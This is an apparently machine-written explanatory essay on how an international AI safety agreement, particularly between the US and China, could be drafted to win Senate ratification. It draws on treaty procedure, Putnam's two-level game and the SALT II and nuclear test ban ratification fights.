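# Designing an international AI safety agreement that can win domestic ratification

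## What has to happen at home before an AI agreement binds a country?

An international AI safety agreement is a set of promises between governments. It might cover the tests a company runs before releasing a system, what one government tells another after an accident, or which systems nobody may build. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest systems, have no binding agreement of this kind. Even if their leaders signed one, it wouldn't bind either country until that country's own institutions approved the text. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

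American presidents have lost treaties at this stage before. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, and the Senate never voted on it. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, and the Senate voted it down three years later. So before the text is final, it makes sense to ask what the approvers at home will want, because any later change has to be renegotiated with the other side.

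### From signature to entry into force

People often confuse four steps that can be months or decades apart: signature, legislative approval, ratification and entry into force. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, on 8 April 2010. The Senate gave its advice and consent, the constitutional term for its approval, on 22 December. Obama ratified the treaty on 2 February 2011 by signing the instrument of ratification. Three days later the two governments exchanged their instruments and the treaty entered into force. Its limits did not bind either side until then, ten months after the signing.

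Even before ratifying, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This rule comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed through the largest training run in history would probably break it. But the duty is limited, and a government can end it by announcing that it no longer intends to join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

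An agreement between two countries usually enters into force easily once both have ratified it, but entry into force can be the hardest step when there are many parties. The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and after thirty years it is still not in force.

The word "treaty" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...", whatever its title, so a protocol, convention or accord can qualify. In the US Constitution, a treaty is only an agreement that the president makes with the Senate's consent, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". An international agreement that both houses of Congress approved by ordinary legislation would therefore be a treaty under international law but not under the Constitution. Presidents can also make some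 binding agreements alone, as well as political commitments that have no legal force. The procedure that follows applies to the narrow kind, the Article II treaty.

### How a treaty moves through the Senate

The U.S. Senate consents to a treaty and the president then ratifies it, though newspapers often report that the Senate ratified it. *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010), a primer from the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns for arms control, sets out the sequence.

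The president starts the ratification process by submitting the treaty to the Senate, and has no deadline for doing so. The package includes the protocols, annexes and an article-by-article analysis, and can be much longer than the treaty itself. For New START, the primer cites reports of about 20 pages of agreement and as many as 150 pages of associated documents, which contain the verification procedures. An AI agreement that relied on inspections would presumably look similar, so the fight over it might well be about an annex.

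The package goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Other committees, such as Armed Services and Intelligence, can hold hearings and share their views, but only Foreign Relations writes the resolution of advice and consent, the document the Senate votes on. If the committee does nothing, the treaty stays in committee.

Much of the bargaining ends up in that resolution, because the Senate attaches its conditions there. A reservation changes the obligations the United States accepts. An understanding records how the United States reads a clause, and a declaration usually states a policy or intention. Some resolutions are a paragraph long, but the one for the 2002 Moscow Treaty, a short US-Russian agreement on nuclear warheads, was longer than the treaty, according to the Council for a Livable World.

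Senators can add conditions on the floor by simple majority, even though the treaty itself needs two thirds. A treaty's managers can use a condition to win over a doubtful senator without reopening talks with the other government. But 51 senators who dislike the treaty can also attach a reservation that the other government will refuse. Amending the treaty text is more drastic, since the other party has to agree to the change. The Senate did this in 1978 to the treaty on the neutrality of the Panama Canal, although the Council for a Livable World mistakenly claims that it has never amended a treaty's text.

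A majority of senators can vote to bring a treaty to the floor, so the primer slightly overstates the rule when it describes a unanimous consent agreement as a requirement. Without such an agreement, however, opponents can keep the debate going until 60 senators vote to end it, so a determined minority can delay the leadership by weeks. The Council for a Livable World puts Senate consideration at about six weeks for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and nine months for the Moscow Treaty. It expected New START to take five to six months if opponents did not hold it up. The Senate voted more than eight months after signature.

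Even after the Senate approves a treaty, the president may decline to ratify it. William Howard Taft did this in 1912, after senators attached reservations he disliked to his arbitration treaties with Britain and France. A president might do the same with an AI agreement if the Senate's conditions made it unacceptable to other countries, or if a predecessor had signed it.

A treaty that fails on the Senate floor, or never reaches it, stays with the Foreign Relations Committee until the Senate disposes of it or the president withdraws it. Bills, by contrast, lapse when a Congress ends, every two years. Under the Senate's rules, however, each new Congress has to restart proceedings on a pending treaty, so earlier hearings and committee votes no longer count. Richard Nixon submitted the Vienna Convention in 1971, for example, and the Senate has yet to consent to it.

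### Counting two thirds

The U.S. Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which in practice means two thirds of those who vote, provided there is a quorum. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 senators can block it. If 97 vote, it needs 65 and 33 can block it. The Council for a Livable World instead describes the threshold as two thirds "of the Senate", which would always require 67 votes.

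The result can depend on which senators are absent, as well as how many. Suppose 66 senators favour a treaty and 34 oppose it. If all of them vote, it fails by one vote. If three opponents stay away, it passes by 66 to 31, one vote more than it needs. If three supporters stay away instead, it fails by 63 to 34, two votes short. A senator who is unwilling to vote for a treaty can therefore still help it pass by staying away.

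Neither party has held 67 seats in the U.S. Senate since the 1960s. Barring a landslide, a treaty therefore needs votes from both parties to reach the two-thirds required for consent, so its text has to be acceptable to senators in each.

### Putnam's two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this constraint in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. In it, a negotiator bargains with foreign governments at Level I and seeks the approval the deal needs at home at Level II. Putnam called the set of Level I agreements that would win approval at Level II the win-set. Each country has its own, and a deal between two countries can survive only if it lies inside both win-sets.

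Large win-sets make agreement easier. A small one can still help the side that has it, since a president who can truthfully say "my Senate will never accept that" may extract a concession. The risk is that the two win-sets no longer overlap, or that negotiators misjudge them and sign something one side cannot deliver. Putnam called this failure to deliver involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, a government breaks a promise it could have kept. Approval at Level II is also close to a yes-or-no choice, because changing the terms reopens the Level I negotiation.

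An invented example shows how this works for an inspection clause. An agreement to limit large AI training runs has three possible drafts. The light draft relies on satellites and each government's own reports. The middle draft adds short-notice visits to large data centres, under rules that protect company secrets. The intrusive draft also lets inspectors examine the models and code. The 100 senators fall into four blocs: 44 want an agreement and will accept any draft, 20 don't trust the other side and want inspections, 16 worry about secrets and want as few inspections as possible, and 20 will vote no regardless.

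| Draft | Want an agreement (44) | Want inspections (20) | Worry about secrets (16) | Always opposed (20) | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 60, fails |
| Middle | 44 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 68, passes |
| Intrusive | 44 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 64, fails |

The middle draft wins 14 senators who reject the light one but loses 6 who accept it. The intrusive draft wins another 6 but loses 10 who accept the middle one. Only the middle draft is in the American win-set, with one vote to spare. The other two have majority support but fall short of the two-thirds required.

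A deal is possible if Beijing would accept both the light and middle drafts. If it would accept only the light one, the Senate would block the deal, however well the two presidents get on, unless someone changed enough votes, for example through a side payment. If the White House won over 7 of the 20 senators who want inspections by promising, say, more money for defence, the light draft would reach the 67 votes it needs.

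Nobody has numbers like these for AI, and real senators don't sort themselves into four blocs, but the pattern of gains and losses is realistic. Putnam distinguished two situations. In one, everyone at home wants the same thing from a deal, so more concessions from abroad always mean more votes. In the other, some think the deal goes too far and others think it doesn't go far enough. Inspections look like the second situation, so advice to make them stricter or softer is not much use without a count of the votes each change would gain and lose.

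### What kinds of AI agreement people propose

The proposals vary widely in how much legislation they would require. Incident notification, in which one government warns the other when an AI system has done something dangerous, is among the more modest, but even it requires some domestic law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge points out that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

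In the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss shared testing rules that set out what developers must do before they release a system. Two countries could begin by exchanging testing methods without a vote, but making the tests compulsory for private companies would normally need legislation.

A pause would stop the development of more powerful AI systems for a time or until some condition is met. The best-known early version, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, can also be conditional. The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus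 that the work could be done safely. A long pause and a conditional ban are therefore more alike than their names suggest. Either would need enforceable limits on private companies in several countries and a way to check compliance, so either would be far harder to fit within a country's win-set than an incident channel would.

Some members of Congress already want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for Congress to do both, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was asking for domestic action, and as a House member she would have no vote on an Article II treaty.

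The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. If a treaty banned "superintelligence" without defining it, an official who follows that usage could think it banned all AI.

### Where the United States and China stand

The AI talks between China and the United States are at the modest end of that range. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks.

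The presidents' summit in Washington ended the next day with a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two, which nearly match. The White House text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Different terms are good enough for a communiqué, but a treaty would need a definition that both sides accept.

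Each side then described what it wanted from the next round. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, cited people close to the Chinese negotiating team. They hoped to agree on what counts as a major risk, and on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what consequences if it fails to. Bessent's aims were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Consequences for failing to report would make the exchange of information closer to an obligation, which legislatures tend to care about.

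Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Fox News afterwards that both men favoured moderate regulation for safety's sake, as Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as wanting "at least minimum guardrails" and adding that "we didn't get into the definition". (The site appears to compile other outlets' news, so the quotation deserves some caution.) VOA reported that on the same trip he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". It is hard to say which of these positions would guide his decision on an actual treaty. His view matters a great deal because the Senate can't vote on a treaty that he won't submit.

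The most concrete result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His descriptions of the agreement differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he refers once to "any military decisions" and once to "major military operation", which is a much narrower promise. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi's published remarks were more general. In the version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety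 risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

An unwritten understanding is not a treaty, even under the Vienna Convention's broad definition. The September arrangements exist on paper in two versions, but both governments have presented them as a dialogue and a channel, and the Senate has no text to consider. They are currently political commitments, which a later president could drop without anyone's approval.

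UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next US-China AI dialogue, but whether the two sides met that day remains unconfirmed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had already suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. He may be right about the short run, and the weeks around the Shenzhen meeting did little to contradict him. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. By 1 December Beijing had imposed export controls on certain advanced robots, and Washington had announced plans for new 20 per cent tariffs and warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning,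 says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the trade truce expires in January.

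## Why did SALT II never reach a Senate vote?

Senators may hold disputes over chips and tariffs against an AI agreement, even though its text won't mention them. SALT II, the treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is usually said to have failed for a similar reason, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan after Carter signed it. The invasion did stop the treaty, but by then the Senate had had it for six months and nobody had found the 67 votes needed to approve it.

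### What the treaty limited

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

The treaty mostly counted launchers: missile silos, the launch tubes on submarines, and heavy bombers. Satellites can count those but not the warheads inside a missile. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* limits each side to 2,400 launchers on entry into force and 2,250 from 1 January 1981. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* lists three lower ceilings, mainly for missiles carrying several warheads that could each strike a different target.

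| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | Soviet forces in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | about 2,500 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 752 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 | 752 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles based on land | 820 | 608 |

The three smaller Soviet figures come from Moscow's own declaration at signing, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces (FAS, 1979). The total follows from Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, which estimated that Moscow would have to dismantle about 250 launchers, probably ageing land-based missiles. Moscow could still have added 448 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles within the lower total.

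The United States had less to scrap than the Soviet Union. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that it had about 2,240 launchers in service and that Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would need to destroy only several of the 37 old B-52 bombers in storage. Its main concession was a two-and-a-half-year protocol that barred both sides from deploying ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 373 miles. It also left the Soviet Backfire bomber outside the totals and let Moscow keep 308 launchers for very large missiles that the United States couldn't match. Moscow accepted that American missiles and aircraft in Europe wouldn't count, although they could reach Soviet territory.

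Both liberals and conservatives complained about these terms. When the hearings opened in July, the liberal Democrats Edmund Muskie and George McGovern worried about the arms build-up the treaty permitted. The conservative Jake Garn said it legalised a new arms race, according to The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979).

### From the Iranian bases to Afghanistan

In the revolution of early 1979, the United States lost the bases in Iran from which it had monitored Soviet missile tests. The bases mattered because they could intercept telemetry, the data a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Anyone who can read those signals can work out how large the missile is and what it can carry.

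Negotiators were still arguing about the same signals, with Washington insisting that Moscow not encrypt the most essential telemetry. Washington also wanted any missile whose size changed by more than 5 per cent to count as a new type, because the treaty allowed each side only one new land-based missile. Moscow wanted to be able to shrink existing missiles by 12 per cent. Without readable test data, the Americans would have struggled to tell a 5 per cent change from a 12 per cent one. The final text banned encryption that impeded verification but didn't list the data that had to stay readable, so the two sides could still disagree about what counted as impeding.

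John Glenn, a Democratic senator from Ohio, told Carter that the loss of the Iranian bases especially worried him. He favoured arms control but said he would vote no unless he was convinced that the United States could check Soviet compliance. Brown replied that no "significant violation" could escape detection, which left open the possibility that smaller ones could.

By the end of July, though, senators were becoming less doubtful about verification, Marsh found, and were asking for more defence spending instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the treaty "modest but useful". Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose judgement on military matters other senators trusted, said he would support it only if the defence budget rose by 4 to 5 per cent in real terms, rather than the 3 per cent Carter had asked for.

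*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, describes the bargaining that followed. Carter publicly resisted Nunn's figure on 27 July, and Nunn and two colleagues repeated it in a letter on 2 August. Carter conceded part of the increase in early October and announced about 4 per cent on 12 December. He had reason to hesitate, because McGovern and two other liberal senators had already written to warn him against building up weapons the treaty did not limit. Carter therefore faced critics on both sides, which Putnam treats as the harder situation.

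In August, the public learned that US officials disagreed about whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was meant for combat. The brigade had been there since around the time of the 1962 missile crisis, so its "discovery" revealed no new Soviet move, but it delayed the Senate's hearings. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whose history of the fight Kreps and colleagues draw on, found that it also revived doubts about verification because it looked like an intelligence failure.

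The Senate Intelligence Committee then reported on whether the United States could monitor the treaty. According to Senate sources cited in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (Mohr, 1979), the report praised American monitoring but drew no firm conclusion about whether the treaty could be verified. The White House nevertheless welcomed the report in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* as grounds for treating the matter as "satisfactorily resolved".

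The Foreign Relations Committee began considering amendments on 15 October. FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) explains that members sorted them into those that Moscow need not hear about, those that the president would announce to Moscow without needing a reply, and those that required Soviet agreement. Treaty supporters called the last group "killer" amendments, and the administration lined up eight of the committee's 15 members to vote them down. Two of the defeated amendments were Glenn's. The first would have required Moscow to promise not to impede American monitoring of test signals. The second, which would have required Moscow to give notice of long-range missile tests inside its own borders, lost 10 to 5, according to Guidry's *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (1979).

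McGovern had more success with a declaration calling for deep arms cuts in the next treaty, which he had made a condition of his vote. It required nothing from the Soviet Union, and the committee accepted it unanimously.

In November the committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, which was enough to send it to the floor. The same 60 per cent share in the full Senate would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed for approval.

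The Armed Services Committee had no formal say over the resolution, but it published a report anyway. In late November, opponents leaked a hostile staff draft and claimed that 11 of the committee's 17 members would endorse it. At least one of the 11 promptly said he wouldn't, according to The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979). Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat and the Senate's leading authority on nuclear arms, wrote the final report, which came out in December. It condemned the treaty as unequal and destabilising, as three Republican senators later reminded Ronald Reagan in *Letter to Ronald Reagan from James A. McClure, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms*. Nunn voted against releasing the report, but on 17 December he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's slipping military position.

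Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, to delay the debate. In its statement, the White House (1980) maintained that ratification was in the national interest but called considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time". Carter did not withdraw the treaty, though later accounts often say he did. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reports that both he and Byrd stressed that it remained on the Senate's calendar. The Senate never took it up again.

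### Verification, distrust or linkage?

Verification was the treaty's most technical weakness, but it probably lost the treaty fewer votes than the attention it received would suggest. Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican who knew electronics well, studied the Intelligence Committee's 14 volumes and decided that the United States could verify the treaty, but still planned to vote against it. Verification was the real objection for Glenn, however, and the administration handled him badly. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, recounts that Glenn asked in November 1977 for a simple chart showing how well the United States could verify each type of weapon. He got it the following June from a mid-level official, while agencies were still disputing some of the numbers. Glenn ended up opposing the treaty. According to *Time*, his opposition might sway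 several undecided senators, and the margin was so thin that several could have decided the outcome.

Distrust of Carter explains more. In March 1977 the Senate confirmed his chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, by only 58 votes to 40. It takes 34 votes to block a treaty, and many of the 40 thought Warnke would be too soft on Moscow. Carter then cancelled the B-1 bomber, planned to withdraw troops from Korea and decided not to deploy the neutron bomb. Platt reports that in polls during 1977 and 1978, low confidence in the negotiators shaped opinion of the talks more than any other factor. Nunn's demand also fits this explanation, since he had some concerns about the text but cared mainly about the defence programme.

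(Kreps and colleagues think presidents with a dovish reputation generally pay more for votes, a theory that the treaties which passed can test.)

Party and ambition mattered as well as trust. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, announced his opposition in June 1979 while preparing to run for president. Carter had made it easier for Baker to oppose the treaty. According to Platt, the administration didn't consult Baker between March and October 1977, while it was changing its negotiating position, and in 1978 Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent in Tennessee. Platt blames mismanagement more than the treaty's content. The two are hard to separate, because senators are less forgiving of clumsy briefings from a president they already distrust.

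Linkage means making a treaty depend on how the other side behaves elsewhere. Carter's officials usually rejected it, but in 1978 some of them said that Soviet activity in the Horn of Africa, where Moscow was backing Ethiopia, would affect the arms talks. Brian Atwood, who had handled the State Department's relations with Congress, later called the result "self-inflicted linkage", meaning that the administration had made its opponents' best argument respectable. When Carter asked for the delay, Baker said with some satisfaction that the administration had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way".

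Linkage explains why there was no debate in early 1980, but it explains less well why support was weak before then. In the NBC News and Associated Press polls that Platt cites, the share of Americans in favour of the treaty fell from 72 per cent in April 1979 to 50 per cent in July, before the brigade became news. By September it was 43 per cent, with 50 per cent opposed. Gallup found informed opinion about evenly split in September and again the following March, so the invasion of Afghanistan hardly changed opinion on that measure. Senators had more than polls to weigh, but public support had fallen well before the invasion.

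### Would it have passed without Afghanistan?

People close to the fight disagree about why SALT II never reached a vote, and the head counts can't settle it. In November 1978, Madeleine Albright, then handling congressional relations for the National Security Council, wrote that the administration had to keep every vote it had and convert 20 of the 24 undecided senators, which implies it had about 47 of the 67 votes it needed. Edward Rowny, a general who resigned from the negotiating team and campaigned against the treaty, later recalled that it had about 55 votes before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *Edward L. Rowny*).

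| When | Who counted | For or leaning for | Undecided | Against or leaning against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1978 | Albright | about 47 | 24 | about 29 |
| Spring 1979 | Cranston | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Late 1979 | Rowny, from memory | about 55 | not given | not given |

Cranston's figures meant the treaty needed all 50 of its likely supporters and 17 of the 20 undecided senators. That is 85 per cent of the undecided, compared with 83 per cent in Albright's count, so about five months of work had hardly changed the odds.

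There is decent evidence that the Senate could have approved SALT II. Caldwell concluded that it would have done so in mid-to-late August 1979, and Kreps and colleagues think approval remained plausible even after the brigade affair and the start of the Iranian hostage crisis. When Nunn opened the bargaining over the budget, one conservative opponent told The Washington Post, "I smell ratification." FAS predicted in its December issue that the treaty would probably pass with slight changes. It expected the administration to first secure about 53 firm votes to defeat amendments, then win the rest by agreeing to a few changes that Moscow could accept.

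On the other side, an aide to the conservative senator Jesse Helms was already calling the treaty "dead in the water", the same words Rowny used later. Both men wanted it to fail, so their testimony deserves somewhat less weight. It is harder to dismiss Mohr's report that informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by The New York Times, had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. In October, one of Guidry's Senate sources had described the outcome as "too close to call".

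Caldwell's August date also has a problem, because the Foreign Relations Committee was still holding hearings on 2 August and didn't start on amendments until mid-October. An August vote would have needed a different timetable from the beginning, and it would have come before Carter met most of Nunn's demands. By the time he had met them, the debate was slipping into 1980 and the presidential primaries, and The Washington Post found that the treaty's supporters and opponents agreed that delay helped the opponents.

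On this evidence, the treaty was probably some votes short in December, with a slim chance of reaching 67 if Nunn supported it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended that chance. Reagan, then running for president, said the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid a defeat. That was a campaign jibe, but the head counts don't disprove it.

### Seven years of observing an unratified treaty

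Both governments still kept to most of the limits. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records pledges by Carter, Brezhnev and, later, Reagan to observe the treaty without ratifying it. Reagan's pledge was surprising because he had called SALT II "fatally flawed" and had argued in May 1980 that observing it before ratification would break the US Arms Control and Disarmament Act. After he won the election, Carter urged him at a White House meeting to honour the terms, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Reagan's administration was observing them in 1982.

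FAS had predicted something like this in February 1979, arguing that if the Senate rejected the treaty, both sides might still keep to its guidelines, at least for a time. It cited the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two governments had signed in 1974. The Senate hadn't acted on that treaty, yet both governments were keeping their underground nuclear tests within its 150-kiloton limit. Both sides observed these unratified limits because each gave up little that it wanted to do, and each could watch the other and drop the limits if the other did.

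The arrangement ended on 28 November 1986, when the United States equipped another B-52 with cruise missiles and exceeded the ceiling of 1,320. Had the treaty been ratified, it would have expired at the end of 1985. The Los Angeles Times article *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II* reported that, within weeks of the breach, 57 senators, ten of them Republicans, signed a letter urging Reagan to return to the limits. That was still ten short of the 67 votes the Senate needs to approve a treaty, and the letter wasn't binding.

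Observing the treaty also did not require Moscow to meet its most burdensome obligation, scrapping about 250 launchers, because the ceilings of 2,400 and 2,250 depended on entry into force. Reagan's administration accused Moscow of violating the encryption clause, and the two governments had no agreed list of data to settle the dispute.

So the two sides kept to a rough freeze that either could abandon without breaking a treaty in force. Two countries might also observe an unratified AI agreement if its compute threshold, the amount of computing above which its rules applied, were higher than anything either planned to use soon. A pause in training would be different, because companies would have to stop work already under way.

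### What a drafter can take from the case

The lesson about timing has the best support. Carter inherited the outline of a deal from 1974 and nearly finished it in late 1977, but he didn't sign until June 1979. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, later thought the Senate would probably have approved a treaty concluded eight to 12 months earlier. Brzezinski had his own record to defend, but people on both sides said at the time that delay helped the treaty's opponents. A negotiator who expects a hard vote should therefore settle for fewer provisions if that saves a year, and should agree on a timetable with the Senate's leaders before signing.

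The case also supports, almost as strongly, the advice to put cuts and caps in separate provisions. Governments may observe a cap near their existing plans for years without ratifying it, but they are unlikely to dismantle or shut down anything without ratifying an agreement to do so. A drafter who needs cuts therefore needs enough votes for ratification.

It would also help to learn what the senators whom others follow want in return for their support before the text is final. Nunn stated his conditions publicly a month after the signing, and Carter didn't come close to meeting them until December. The record shows that Nunn could be persuaded, but not that he would have brought enough colleagues with him, so this lesson is only moderately well supported.

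SALT II is a useful guide to drafting monitoring clauses, but weaker evidence about how to win votes. An agreement shouldn't depend on listening posts that could be lost to a revolution in a third country, and it should list the data that each side must leave readable. For AI, that might mean naming the records that a data centre has to keep and show to inspectors. Better clauses might have won over Glenn and perhaps a few others, but they wouldn't have won over Goldwater.

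Platt also advises presidents to choose a position on linkage and stick to it. This sensible advice would have spared Carter the charge of inconsistency, but a consistent policy probably wouldn't have survived the invasion of Afghanistan either. His least certain recommendation is that an administration should emphasise, and at times overstate, a treaty's importance. Carter's team mostly presented SALT II as a modest step, and public support fell. Support might have fallen anyway, and senators who had read the treaty's ceilings could see that it was modest.

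## Why did the Senate reject the nuclear test ban in 1999?

Carter kept SALT II from a recorded defeat by asking for a delay before the Senate began its debate. Clinton asked for a delay on the CTBT in October 1999, and 62 senators supported one, but the vote went ahead. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. With 99 senators voting it needed 66, so it fell 18 short. (Accounts that put the gap at 19 assume a threshold of 67.)

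### What the treaty bans

Each party to the treaty promises not to set off a nuclear explosion of any kind, whether or not it is testing a weapon, and to prevent such explosions anywhere it controls. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, under water and in space, so the main addition was the ban on underground tests. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

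The treaty also sets up the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 detect vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles or gas, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. All the stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to governments.

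A government that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. The inspected country may keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings, under a principle called managed access. Inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force.

The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list therefore includes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. Any one of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it.

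### Two years without a hearing

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997. Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats, so he needed at least 22 of them even if every Democrat supported him. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina conservative who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, made the test ban wait behind two agreements that Clinton hadn't yet submitted. One was a set of changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a treaty Helms disliked because it barred a national missile defence. The other was the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the January 1998 letter in which Helms set out this condition, and said that Helms had kept his word. By then the committee had still held no hearing on the test ban itself.

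The Democrats responded by publicly demanding a vote. Clinton asked for approval in his State of the Union addresses of 1998 and 1999. All 45 Democratic senators asked Helms in a letter to allow a vote in time for a conference of ratifying states opening in Vienna on 6 October 1999. They also threatened to obstruct the Senate's other work, as Faust and Kvartalnov (2022) recount in *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake*, a paper that argues for ratification.

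Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, was meanwhile organising the opposition. He gave colleagues briefing books and arranged for them to meet former defence and laboratory officials who opposed the treaty. In February 1999 his staff counted 24 senators firmly against it, ten short of the number needed to block it, and by September they counted 42.

On 30 September, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered the Democrats the vote they wanted, to be held a week later after ten hours of debate. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, objected that this was too little time, and they reached an agreement the next day. According to the Congressional Record (1999), the official transcript of the Senate's debates, debate would open on 8 October and last 14 hours, plus up to four hours on each of two amendments, one from each leader. Senators could offer no other amendments, reservations, conditions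 or understandings.

The limit on amendments ruled out most of the usual bargaining over conditions. The Democrats used their one amendment for six safeguards that Clinton had proposed. Under the last one, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. The Democrats could not then offer other conditions to senators with different concerns.

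Daschle called the procedure unfair and even dangerous but accepted it, hoping to persuade two thirds of the Senate by 12 October. If Kyl's count was right, at least nine firm opponents would have had to change their minds within 11 days.

### Who had decided before the debate opened

The transcripts don't name all of Kyl's 42, but they show that the Republicans with the most control over the treaty already opposed it. On 10 September Lott told the Senate that he thought it was "the wrong thing to do", in remarks reprinted by the State Department's International Information Programs. John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said on 30 September that secret material had convinced him to oppose the treaty. The next day he described his opposition as "very strong", although his committee had not yet held its hearings on the treaty. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat who supported the treaty,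 acknowledged that Helms thought it was bad for the country.

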